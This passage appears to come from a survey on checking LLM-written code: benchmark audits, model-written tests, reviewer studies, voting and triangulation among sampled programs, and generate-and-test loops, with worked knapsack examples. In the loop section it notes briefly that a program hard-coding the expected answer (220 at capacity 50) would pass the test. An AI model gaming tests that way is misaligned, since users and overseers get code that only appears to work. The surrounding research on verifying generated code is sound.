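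*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent audit of coding agents. It covers 4,487 solutions by Claude Opus, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. For each solution, an agent listed the task's requirements and wrote tests for any that the solution seemed to violate. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the audited solution failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested.

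| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

One refuted solution added a feature to a language interpreter that lets users assign values to a stepped slice of a list. The solution wrote into the list while still reading from it, so assigning `[1, 2, 3]` to its own reverse would produce `[1, 2, 1]` instead of `[3, 2, 1]`. The official tests only assigned values from a separate list. Random inputs rarely reach boundary cases like this one.

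Yao and colleagues refuted 34.4% of the passing solutions overall, but 80% of the refutations came from the DeepSWE benchmark, and the rate across the other four was 18.6%. The verdicts also depend on how strictly one reads a task. A reduced version of the audit reused each test on every solution to the same task, and only about half of its refutations matched those of the full audit. The researchers attribute the mismatch mainly to vague task descriptions.

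*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate for SWE-bench Verified than TestJack's audit does. It checked Claude Opus 4.8's patches against formal specifications and found counterexamples to about a quarter of those that had passed the tests. TestJack's audit used patches from a different model, and a formal specification may specify details that the original task left open. Both studies suggest that passing the official tests is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, but they differ on how much weaker.

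Tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision of SWE-bench Pro that repaired 102 of 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required details, such as exact strings, that weren't in the task description. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited its own benchmark and changed 9.0% of the verdicts, with 83 programs going from passing to failing and 87 from failing to passing. An audit that looks only at passing programs, as TestJack does, can't find programs that were wrongly failed.

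### When the model writes its own tests

A user without tests can ask the model for some. If the model has just written the greedy program, it may trace the code at capacity 50, get 160, and write a test that expects 160. The program then passes the test, although both are wrong.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how faulty code in a model's context affects the tests it writes. They collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose for each task the one that failed the fewest reference tests, and had the models write new tests for the chosen programs. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh conversation with only the task description detected about 25%. Adding the description to a prompt that already contained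 the code made almost no difference, which suggests that the models relied on the code when it was in the prompt.

The tests in all these set-ups usually executed more than 95% of the lines, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, because a test that triggers a fault detects it only if the test's expected value is right. The researchers infer that seeing the code mainly made the expected values less accurate, though they didn't measure this directly.

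Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had models write tests for 318 methods from real Java projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version, and ran every test on both versions. When the prompt contained the buggy version, 3.84% of the tests passed on the buggy code and failed on the fixed code, which means they asserted the bug. When the prompt contained the fixed version, 0.46% did. The share of tests that caught the bug was 2.98% with buggy code in the prompt and 8.51% with fixed code. Models that wrote more bug-catching tests from fixed code also wrote more bug-asserting tests from buggy code, perhaps because they follow the code in the prompt more closely.

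Zhao and colleagues found that model-written tests caught more bugs when the model writing them could not see the code. They had a model describe what each buggy method was meant to do, then gave only this description to the model writing the tests. On average, the tests caught bugs in 73 methods, up from 45. Including the code alongside the description removed most of the benefit.

A model that writes tests from the problem statement can't copy a mistake from the code, but it can repeat the mistake for the same reason. If it treats the ratio rule as optimal, it can still write 160 as the expected value. Even when Konstantinou and colleagues used fresh conversations, the tests missed about three quarters of the faults, although the way these faults were selected made them harder than average.

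The model also has to work out each expected value without running any code, and it often gets the value wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) reports that only 35–51% of the tests that a small Gemma model wrote for one benchmark were valid. An invalid test can lead a user or an agent to change a correct program so that it passes. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (Taherkhani, Shin et al., 2024) describes a filter that removes tests whose tokens the model was uncertain about, which raised the share of valid ones. Because the filter relies on the model's uncertainty, it has trouble catching a wrong value that the model wrote with confidence.

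### What reviewers notice

People do badly at the same judgment. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers assessed generated assertions (statements of what should be true when a program runs). They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both cases. Poor explanations alongside the assertions made them less accurate and more confident. This last result is the clearest evidence that fluent text can mislead a reviewer, although judging an assertion is a smaller task than judging a program.

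Comments seem to make generated code more persuasive. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave programmers generated JavaScript solutions, with or without generated comments, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled those solutions. Programmers adopted more of the code when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. The researchers did not measure whether comments also made programmers miss more errors.

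Expectations also affect what reviewers look for. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants, or 37.5%, changed their criteria when code was labeled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logical errors and more problems of style or consistency. A reviewer with that expectation is poorly prepared to catch the semantic error in the greedy program, whose style is fine. Other participants trusted AI less and looked harder for faulty logic.

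Using a model as the reviewer doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected correct programs and accepted faulty ones, and that more elaborate prompts could make them more critical of correct code.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), in which researchers planted bugs in generated code that 917 students were using for programming exercises. The students still succeeded in 89.57% of 2,636 sessions. They could test and repair the code as well as read it, which fits Willison's advice to run the code and, better still, to see it fail and then fix it. Most of the planted bugs were small local changes, such as a different operator or number, so students may not do as well when the algorithm itself is wrong.

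## When agreement between separate solutions is evidence

A user who doesn't know the best knapsack value at capacity 50 can still notice that two programs disagree about it. If one returns 160 and the other 220, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing programs with each other needs no expected values, so it offers a way around the oracle problem. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several programs from the model with the same prompt, at a temperature above zero.
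2. Run them all on the same inputs.
3. Put two programs in the same group if their outputs match on every input.
4. If the largest group is large enough, accept any program from it. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no program.

The groups depend on what the programs do, not how they are written, so a recursive solution and one that fills a table are in the same group if both are correct. Separating the greedy program from the correct ones requires an input such as capacity 50, where their outputs differ.

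The procedure works only if wrong programs disagree with one another. Correct programs all compute the same function, so they form one group. If the wrong programs are spread over many small groups, a large group is probably the correct one, but if many samples contain the same error, the largest group can be wrong.

### What three agreeing programs are worth

Suppose each of three sampled programs is wrong with probability 0.4. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases. If they share every error, all three are wrong in 40% of cases, and the second and third programs add no information.

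If errors are independent, unanimous agreement is stronger evidence than the 6.4% chance of three wrong programs suggests, because wrong programs agree only when they are wrong in the same way. All three are right in 21.6% of cases. If there are ten equally likely wrong behaviours, all three show the same one in only 10 × 0.04³ = 0.064% of cases, so about 0.3% of unanimous results are wrong. If there is only one possible wrong behaviour, 23% are wrong. If the programs share all their errors, 40% are wrong, the same as for one program.

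Samples from one model are independent draws, which makes the 6.4% tempting. But they are independent only for a given prompt, and the 0.4 is an average over many tasks. If $p$ is the probability of an error on a particular task, the chance that all three programs are wrong is the average of $p^3$ over tasks, which is never below the cube of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[p^3]\ge(\mathbb{E}[p])^3$$

A model whose error probability $p$ is 0.1 on half its tasks and 0.7 on the other half has an average error of 0.4, and all three samples are wrong 17.2% of the time. A model that is always wrong on 40% of tasks and always right on the rest has the same average error, but all three samples are wrong 40% of the time.

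Template reuse makes samples more likely to share an error. When a request resembles a familiar problem, many of the samples are likely to reuse that problem's algorithm and return the same wrong values, whereas slips such as a misplaced index tend to produce different ones. Every program that sorts by ratio returns 160 at capacity 50, whatever its variable names. In AlgoBench's knapsack problem, GT003, all the sampled submissions used the greedy rule, so a vote among them would have been unanimous.

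### Functional clustering

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) applies the four steps almost unchanged. It measures confidence as the share of samples in the largest group. A model writes only the test inputs, so it can't supply wrong expected outputs. The method assumes that each input has exactly one correct output and that errors are essentially random.

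They prove a bound on sampling error. Suppose a behaviour has probability $C$ under the model and the threshold for acceptance is $\tau>C$. The chance that the behaviour's share of $n$ samples reaches the threshold anyway is at most

$$\exp\left[-n\left(\tau\ln\frac{\tau}{C}+(1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-C}\right)\right]$$

For 100 samples and a gap of 0.2 between $C$ and $\tau$, they put this probability at about one in a million. That figure is correct when $C$ and $\tau$ are near 0 or 1, but for $C=0.4$ and $\tau=0.6$ the bound is about 3 in 10,000. More importantly, $C$ is the probability of a behaviour, whether right or wrong. If 80% of a model's programs use the ratio rule, more samples only make it more certain that the greedy group will pass a threshold of 0.6.

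In their experiments on HumanEval with GPT-4o, a threshold meant to allow 2% errors gave 85.2% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for a single sample, and left roughly 12–15% of tasks unanswered. Four accepted programs were wrong, which is closer to 3% of the accepted answers than 2%. In all four cases the task description was ambiguous, and the model solved the task once they added a clarifying sentence.

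LiveCodeBench was harder. For each task, Ravuri and Amarasinghe pooled 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. A program picked at random from this pool was correct about 35% of the time, and always accepting the largest group raised this to 51%. To get fewer errors, the method had to abstain on most tasks. They also looked at the tasks where the largest group was wrong, sorted them by cause, and recalculated the results with some of them excluded.

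| LiveCodeBench tasks included | Answered with no errors | Answered with at most 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 219 | 15.1% | 31.1% |
| Without 7 that allow several valid outputs | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| Also without 14 where the programs missed a constraint | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| Also without 17 where they used a wrong algorithm | 43.1% | 50.8% |

The paper's headline figures come from the second row, where 63% of tasks must be abandoned to reach an error rate of 2%, and 84% to reach no errors. On all 219 tasks, the figures are 69% and 85%. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same tasks, so errors would probably be more common on new ones. Even without that problem, finding no errors in 33 accepted answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

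Ravuri and Amarasinghe attribute the remaining errors to misread prompts, but the tasks in their wrong-algorithm category also have a large effect on the results. Their example is a program that uses a greedy method in place of dynamic programming. Removing these 17 tasks, after removing those with missed constraints, raises the number answered without error from 54 to 78. The groups of matching wrong programs on these tasks were large enough to force the threshold up, which made the method reject correct programs on other tasks.

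The thresholds also did less for models used alone. The researchers set each model's threshold so that the model gave as many correct answers as a single sample would on average. At that setting, about 10% of GPT-4o's accepted answers were wrong, 13% of GPT-4.1's and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's.

### Incoherence

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove a result about correctness itself, though it works in only one direction. For a given task, they define the error $E$ as the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. The incoherence $I$ is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on it. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and each is wrong with probability $E$, so

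$$I\le 2E$$

Half the incoherence is therefore a lower bound on the error. Suppose a tester draws knapsack capacities uniformly from 1 to 60, the greedy program is wrong on half of them, and 70% of the samples are greedy while the rest are correct. The error is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the incoherence is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the lower bound is 0.105. If every sample is greedy, the error rises to 0.5, but the incoherence and the lower bound both fall to zero.

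The proof assumes that each input has one correct output. Under that assumption, disagreement always means that the model produces some wrong programs for the task. But it flags the task, not a particular program, so one wrong sample can flag a task even if the other nine are right. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method finds about two thirds of incorrect programs also refers to tasks.

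Valentin and colleagues show that ruling out incoherence above a level $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\epsilon)$ comparisons, or 299 for a level of 1% and a confidence of 95%. This test certifies only that a model's programs agree, so a model that always returned the greedy program would pass. They nevertheless describe it as a way to certify that a model generates correct programs.

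The researchers tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from MBPP. They drew ten programs per task and compared random pairs on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement flagged 66% of the HumanEval tasks where a model made any errors, and 69% of those in MBPP. The average error in HumanEval was 11% over all tasks and 5% on tasks with no disagreement. In MBPP, it was 30% over all tasks and 19% on tasks with no disagreement. They don't report how many tasks a user would abandon by rejecting every task with a disagreement.

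The averages hide large differences between models. The longer version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), lists the results for each. These are some of them for HumanEval:

| Model | Error, all tasks | Error, tasks with no disagreement | Faulty tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 2.6% | 92% |
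| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.6% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 4.2% | 72% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 6.0% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 5.3% | 28% |

Agreement between programs was good evidence of correctness for the small Llama model but hardly any evidence for the two Claude models, because most of their errors appeared on tasks where their programs agreed. Some of those errors may be faults in the benchmark, since ten programs can agree on a sensible reading of an ambiguous description and still differ from the reference solution.

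More varied samples exposed more errors. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the share of faulty MBPP tasks flagged from 54% to 81%, and drawing 50 programs instead of ten increased it from 72% to 81%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised it only from 68% to 74%. Most missed errors therefore seem to come from programs that behave alike rather than from too few inputs.

Valentin and colleagues also suggest using incoherence to rank models without reference solutions. Their rankings had a correlation with pass@1 rankings of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. However, such a ranking favours models that repeat their errors. On MBPP, Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest average incoherence, but DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest average error.

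### A wrong program that wins the vote

Problem 1999D, from the CodeElo benchmark of contest problems, shows how voting fails when solutions share an error. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version. The program receives a target word and a string with some letters replaced by question marks. It must fill in the question marks so that the target's letters appear in order, though not necessarily side by side, or report that this is impossible. For `ab??e` and the target `abcde`, the answer is `abcde`.

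GPT-4o writes a correct program with probability 0.07. With probability 0.23, it makes its most common error, which is failing to move on to the target's next letter in the main loop, and the resulting program reports that the example above is impossible. Among 30 samples, about seven would share this fault and two would be correct. A plurality vote would return the wrong program because it accepts the largest group whatever its size, while a majority vote would abstain because no group is likely to reach the required half of the samples.

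Drawing more samples doesn't help. Two random samples share the fault with probability 0.23² = 0.053 and are both correct with probability 0.07² = 0.005, so two samples that agree are about 11 times as likely to share the fault as to be correct.

### Semantic triangulation

Dai and colleagues try to make errors independent by having the model also solve a related problem that probably needs a different algorithm. Their method, semantic triangulation, then checks whether the two solutions fit together. Suppose a correct solution to the related problem also has probability 0.07, but the mistake that would fit the common fault has probability 0.01 (an invented figure). Two correct programs then fit together with probability 0.0049, and two wrong ones with probability 0.0023, so the odds favour the correct program by about 2 to 1.

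For problem 1999D, the method works as follows:

1. The model rewrites the task as two others. The enumeration task is to list every valid way to fill in the question marks. The inverse task is to take the original string and a completed one and list every target that would allow that completion.
2. The model writes several programs for each of the three tasks.
3. The tool looks for an enumerator and an inverse that fit. For every completion the enumerator lists, the inverse must list the original target, and the same must hold in the other direction.
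4. The tool accepts a program for the original task if its answers appear in the lists from an enumerator that passed. If no programs fit, it abstains.

A program with the common fault fails step 4, because "impossible" is not in the list for `ab??e`. Many tasks have several valid answers (`??` with the target `a` could become `aa` or `ab`), and ordinary grouping would separate correct programs that choose different ones. Comparing answers with a list also avoids this problem.

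The theory requires each behaviour on the original task to fit exactly one behaviour on the changed task, with correct programs fitting correct ones. Dai and colleagues used Lean, a proof checker, to prove that their main checks meet both conditions. They also prove that, in a simplified model of how language models err, some change of problem beats plurality voting on average. This proof assumes that the language model confuses certain problems, that its errors have different probabilities, and that the change affects the probability of correct solutions less than that of wrong ones. The change used in the proof swaps those confused problems, whereas the practical method inverts the original problem. The proofs therefore don't establish that inversion makes a real model's errors independent, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

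The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 LiveCodeBench problems and 31 CodeElo problems with several valid answers, with 30 samples each time. The tool checks the fit by running programs on generated inputs, so a check can pass by luck. On LiveCodeBench, programs that passed were correct about 16 percentage points more often than those that passed the strongest alternative check. Translating the problem into Chinese or shifting a number in it by one made little difference, so rewording alone doesn't make the errors independent.

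With triangulation, the error rate among accepted programs on LiveCodeBench was about 7 percentage points lower than with majority voting. Triangulation abstained somewhat more often, although with GPT-4o it found correct programs for five problems on which the majority vote abstained. On the CodeElo problems, the error rate was about 10 points lower, but with only 31 problems the difference was not statistically significant. For DeepSeek-V3 on those problems, only 12.5% of the programs accepted by majority vote were correct. Triangulation took 2.5 times as long as plurality voting and used 4.9 times as many tokens.

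In 66% of triangulation's failures, it abstained although a correct program was available, mostly because the model couldn't solve the changed problem. In the other 34%, it accepted a wrong program. Half of those cases came from errors shared between the two problems, often because the model had solved the inverse problem by calling its own solution to the original.

The knapsack problem is vulnerable to this. One inverse task is to list every whole-number capacity at which the best value is 160. The correct answer is 30 to 39. A model could write a program that applies the greedy rule to each capacity and lists 30 to 59. That list is wrong, but it agrees fully with the greedy program. Dai and colleagues warn that their methods may not work for optimisation problems.

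### How often models share errors

Dai and colleagues also measured how concentrated each model's errors were. They calculated the entropy of the wrong groups, scaled so that 1 means the groups are equally large and values near 0 mean that one group dominates. The entropy was 0.65 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest group was wrong in 52% of all model-task combinations. In many of these, no sample was correct, so abstaining was the only good option. Among the combinations with at least one correct sample, a wrong group was larger than every correct group in 12%.

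Using several models should help if their errors differ, but the evidence for this is thinner. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, for the claim that different models also make the same mistakes, but they don't measure this themselves. Ravuri and Amarasinghe say that pooled models tend to disagree when one of them settles on a flawed reading. Yet to eliminate errors on LiveCodeBench, they had to require agreement among 57 of 100 programs, 50 from each of two models. This suggests that some group of more than 50 agreeing programs was wrong, and that group would have included programs from both models.

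### Rare domains

All the experiments on the three methods used Python and general programming benchmarks, so none tested a rare language or a specialised field. Valentin and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other languages, which Ravuri and Amarasinghe leave for later work.

The results are likely to depend on how the model fails. In a language such as Whitespace, where most generated programs don't start, a method that rejects failed runs would mostly abstain, while one that treats error messages as outputs could group all the failures together and accept them. In a field where the code runs but the model falls back on a familiar algorithm, the samples would probably share the error, and a vote could select it. Triangulation is more likely to work there, but only if the model can solve the changed problem. Failure to do so already caused half of the failures on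 ordinary contest problems.

Researchers could test this directly by sampling 30 programs for each of AlgoBench's altered problems and counting how often the largest group of agreeing programs uses the old algorithm.

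## What loops that run and repair programs achieve

A vote can only choose among programs that a model has already written. A generate-and-test loop runs each program, returns any failure to the model and asks for another attempt:

```python
def generate_and_test(task, tests, max_tries):
    feedback = None
    for _ in range(max_tries):
        program = model(task, feedback)           # draw or revise a candidate
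        feedback = first_failure(program, tests)  # compile, run, compare
        if feedback is None:
            return program                        # accept
    return None                                   # give up
```

Here `first_failure` returns a compile error, a crash message or a wrong output, whichever comes first, and `None` if the program passes every test. Suppose the only knapsack test has capacity 50 and expects 220. The first candidate lacks a colon, so the loop sends back a syntax error. The second is the greedy program, and the feedback is "expected 220, got 160". If the third uses dynamic programming, the loop accepts it. The loop would also accept a greedy program that hard-codes 220 for capacity 50. If the test used capacity 30 instead, the loop would accept the ordinary greedy program and stop there.

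### Older loops

Loops that run and repair programs predate language models. In counterexample-guided synthesis, which dates from the 2000s, a solver proposes a program that works on every input collected so far, and a checker looks for an input on which it fails. The solver then tries again with that input added to the collection. The loop succeeds when the checker shows that no failing input exists. Loops around language models usually use a fixed set of tests, so they can stop at a program that passes those tests but fails on other inputs.

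In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, a language model writes and mutates programs while an automated evaluator guards against wrong ideas (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits files of up to hundreds of lines, compared with 10–20 lines for FunSearch, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions, according to a comparison reprinted in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve scores programs instead of only passing or failing them. It compiles and ranks each new program, and returns only the top-ranked correct ones to the database that supplies later prompts (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

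Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to find mathematical objects, such as a graph with as many edges as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. The evaluator checks the object, so a bug in the program that found it does no harm. A proposed solution to a single knapsack problem can be checked in a similar way, by adding up the weights and values of the chosen items. But this doesn't show that no better set exists, or that the program works on other inputs.

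### Six agents and four esoteric languages

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* provides the clearest evidence of what a loop adds in an unfamiliar language. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents that could edit files and run code the 80 problems of EsoLang-Bench, on which no model had exceeded 11.2% in any esoteric language. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the problems for a language in a fixed order, in a workspace where files persisted between problems. The instructions included a short reference card for the language, with useful patterns and common pitfalls.

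The agents could run candidate programs on their own inputs as often as they liked. They could then submit up to three programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved only if one submission passed all six hidden tests. The agents never saw the hidden inputs or expected outputs. According to the main text, they learned only how many tests a submission had passed, but according to the instructions in the appendix, they would get a verdict on each test.

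| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

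The best and worst mean scores are 88 points apart, whereas the same six agents score within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified. Across three sessions, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems. The agents ran in different software (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), but moving Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode lowered their scores by only one or two problems per language.

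### A program that writes the program

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often avoided writing the language themselves. They wrote Python programs that generated it, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. Nothing in the instructions suggested this. A very small generator for Brainfuck might look like this:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.ptr = "", 0
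    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.ptr
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.ptr = cell
    def add(self, src, dst):          # dst += src; src becomes 0
        self.goto(src); self.code += "[-"
        self.goto(dst); self.code += "+"
        self.goto(src); self.code += "]"
```

On a new `BF` object, `add(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`, which adds the second cell to the first. The Python code tracks the pointer, so the agent no longer has to count cells, which is where many hand-written programs went wrong.

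Opus 4.6 wrote the first three Brainfuck programs by hand, in 5 to 115 bytes. The fourth problem was to add two integers, the task for which an earlier model's program printed the letter U. Opus's first submission, of 1,884 bytes, failed. It then wrote a Python library that stores each number as a row of decimal digits, since a single Brainfuck cell only holds values up to 255. The library generated a program of 24,500 bytes that passed all six tests, and Opus reused it on later problems. (The paper calls the failed submission hand-written. In a transcript that it attributes to a different session, the failed first attempt already comes from a generator, yet the program that passes again has exactly 24,500 bytes. One of the two accounts may be mislabelled.)

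When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 27, and GPT-5.4 went from 79 to 29. Both also solved many fewer problems in Befunge-98. Generators in languages other than Python also worked. Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

To enforce the ban on generators, the researchers removed the agents' shell access, so the agents also could no longer write scripts to run batches of tests or compute expected outputs. This may explain part of the drop, although the main text says that everything else stayed the same. On the study's website, Sharma and colleagues say the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare because the agents could already solve those without a generator. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which says that Opus built a Whitespace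 generator before the first problem, and that Whitespace programs have to come from a script because editing them directly tends to corrupt them.

### What helps a weaker agent

The researchers then tried two ways of passing the strategy on to three weaker agents. In the first, they gave the agents written advice based on Opus's successful session. The advice listed the functions to build and recommended treating Python as a compiler, using decimal digits for numbers and not patching the generated code by hand. In the second, they also gave the agents working helper code, but no solved problems. The table shows problems solved out of 80.

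| Agent and language | Neither | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle two agents mainly lacked the ability to build the necessary code, not the idea of building it. This fits the Brainfuck results, where the helper code managed cells and did decimal arithmetic, better than it fits the Befunge-98 results. According to the appendix, the only helper file for Befunge-98 was a simulator for checking programs, so GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 11 to 64 didn't come from ready-made code for writing Befunge. The agent also already had an interpreter. It may have learned the language's rules by reading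 the simulator, or changed the simulator to show what a program was doing at each step.

More feedback didn't help the weakest agent. Sharma and colleagues limited interpreter runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30, or set no limit. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both languages and Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom at every setting. In weak sessions, agents often edited the target code repeatedly, tried one example and submitted. Greater token use doesn't explain Opus's lead over Sonnet, since Opus solved the first 20 problems in both languages with fewer output tokens.

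Agents also prototype in Python when the target is an ordinary language. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, tested five recent models on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. In the less familiar languages, the agents wrote Python prototypes and repeatedly produced code that didn't compile. They also revised solutions that already passed, and relied on inputs they had invented over the provided tests. Wu and colleagues treat these habits as an inefficient use of tokens, but relying less on the provided tests is reasonable when those tests are weak.

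### What the earlier low scores meant

Sharma and Chopra had presented EsoLang-Bench as a test of genuine reasoning, and its scores suggested that current models could hardly program in these languages. GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies, and its score rose from 0% to 100% in Whitespace and from at most 11.2% to 100% in Befunge-98. The earlier scores therefore measured how well it could write these languages with little room to experiment, and are weak evidence of whether it could work out their rules.

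Feedback alone doesn't explain the improvement, because some of the earlier strategies also returned the interpreter's output, for up to five rounds. The agents could run unlimited experiments and keep the tools they built. Even with generators banned, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved 34% and 36% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with a previous best of 6.2%. But Kimi K2.5, which was in both studies, still solved less than 7% of the problems in three of the four languages with the new tools.

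The new study also makes only the language unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 can solve all 80 problems in Python, so it can use its Python solutions to check its Brainfuck programs on any input it invents. An agent that wrongly applies the ratio rule to the knapsack problem has no such reliable check, because it could compare a greedy Brainfuck program with a Python program that makes the same mistake. The study shows that a loop can overcome an unfamiliar language, but it doesn't test whether a loop can correct a wrong idea about the algorithm.

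Wrong programs can also pass all six hidden tests and be counted as solutions. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes six random tests with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. If an agent submitted up to three such programs with independent faults, one would pass with probability 90%. A program must be wrong on about 39% of inputs to have a 95% chance of failing at least one of six random tests. Well-chosen tests would catch more wrong programs than random ones, but we can't tell from the scores how many more.

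### How far to trust an accepted program

Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are right and $f$ the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the tests let through. If the tests accept every right candidate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose $f$ is 2%, so the tests accept one wrong program in 50. If 80% of candidates are right, an accepted one is right with probability 0.8/0.804, or 99.5%. If 5% are right, the probability is 0.05/0.069, or 72%. Acceptance multiplies the odds of being right by 1/0.02 = 50 in both cases, but the odds start at 4 to 1 in the first and 1 to 19 in the second. Raising the 72% to 99% would require tests that accept only about one wrong program in 1,900.

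Tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early paper on repeated sampling, warns about both kinds of error. If the tests wrongly rejected half of the correct programs, the 72% would fall to 57%.

For a loop with up to $N$ tries, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability of ending with a right program:

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

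Here $a$ is the probability that a candidate is both right and accepted, and $s$ is the probability that the tests accept it. The bracket is the chance that the loop accepts something within $N$ tries, and $a/s$ is the chance that what it accepts is right. Extra tries raise only the first factor. Iyengar's formula assumes a random choice among the accepted candidates, but taking the first one gives the same probability. A loop can therefore stop at its first acceptance without lowering that probability, and in Iyengar's simulations on contest problems this saved 5–25% of the budget.

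With $f$ at 2%, perfect acceptance of right programs and up to 50 tries, the outcomes are:

| Share of candidates that are right | Loop ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 1% | 26% | 52% | 22% |
| 0% | 0% | 64% | 36% |

The last row is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰. The model can't solve the problem here, but the loop usually returns a wrong program that passes every test. A loop that divides its tries among many tasks also stops working on a task once it accepts a program, so the error is final. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which studies how to divide tries this way, reports these false acceptances separately from correct solutions.

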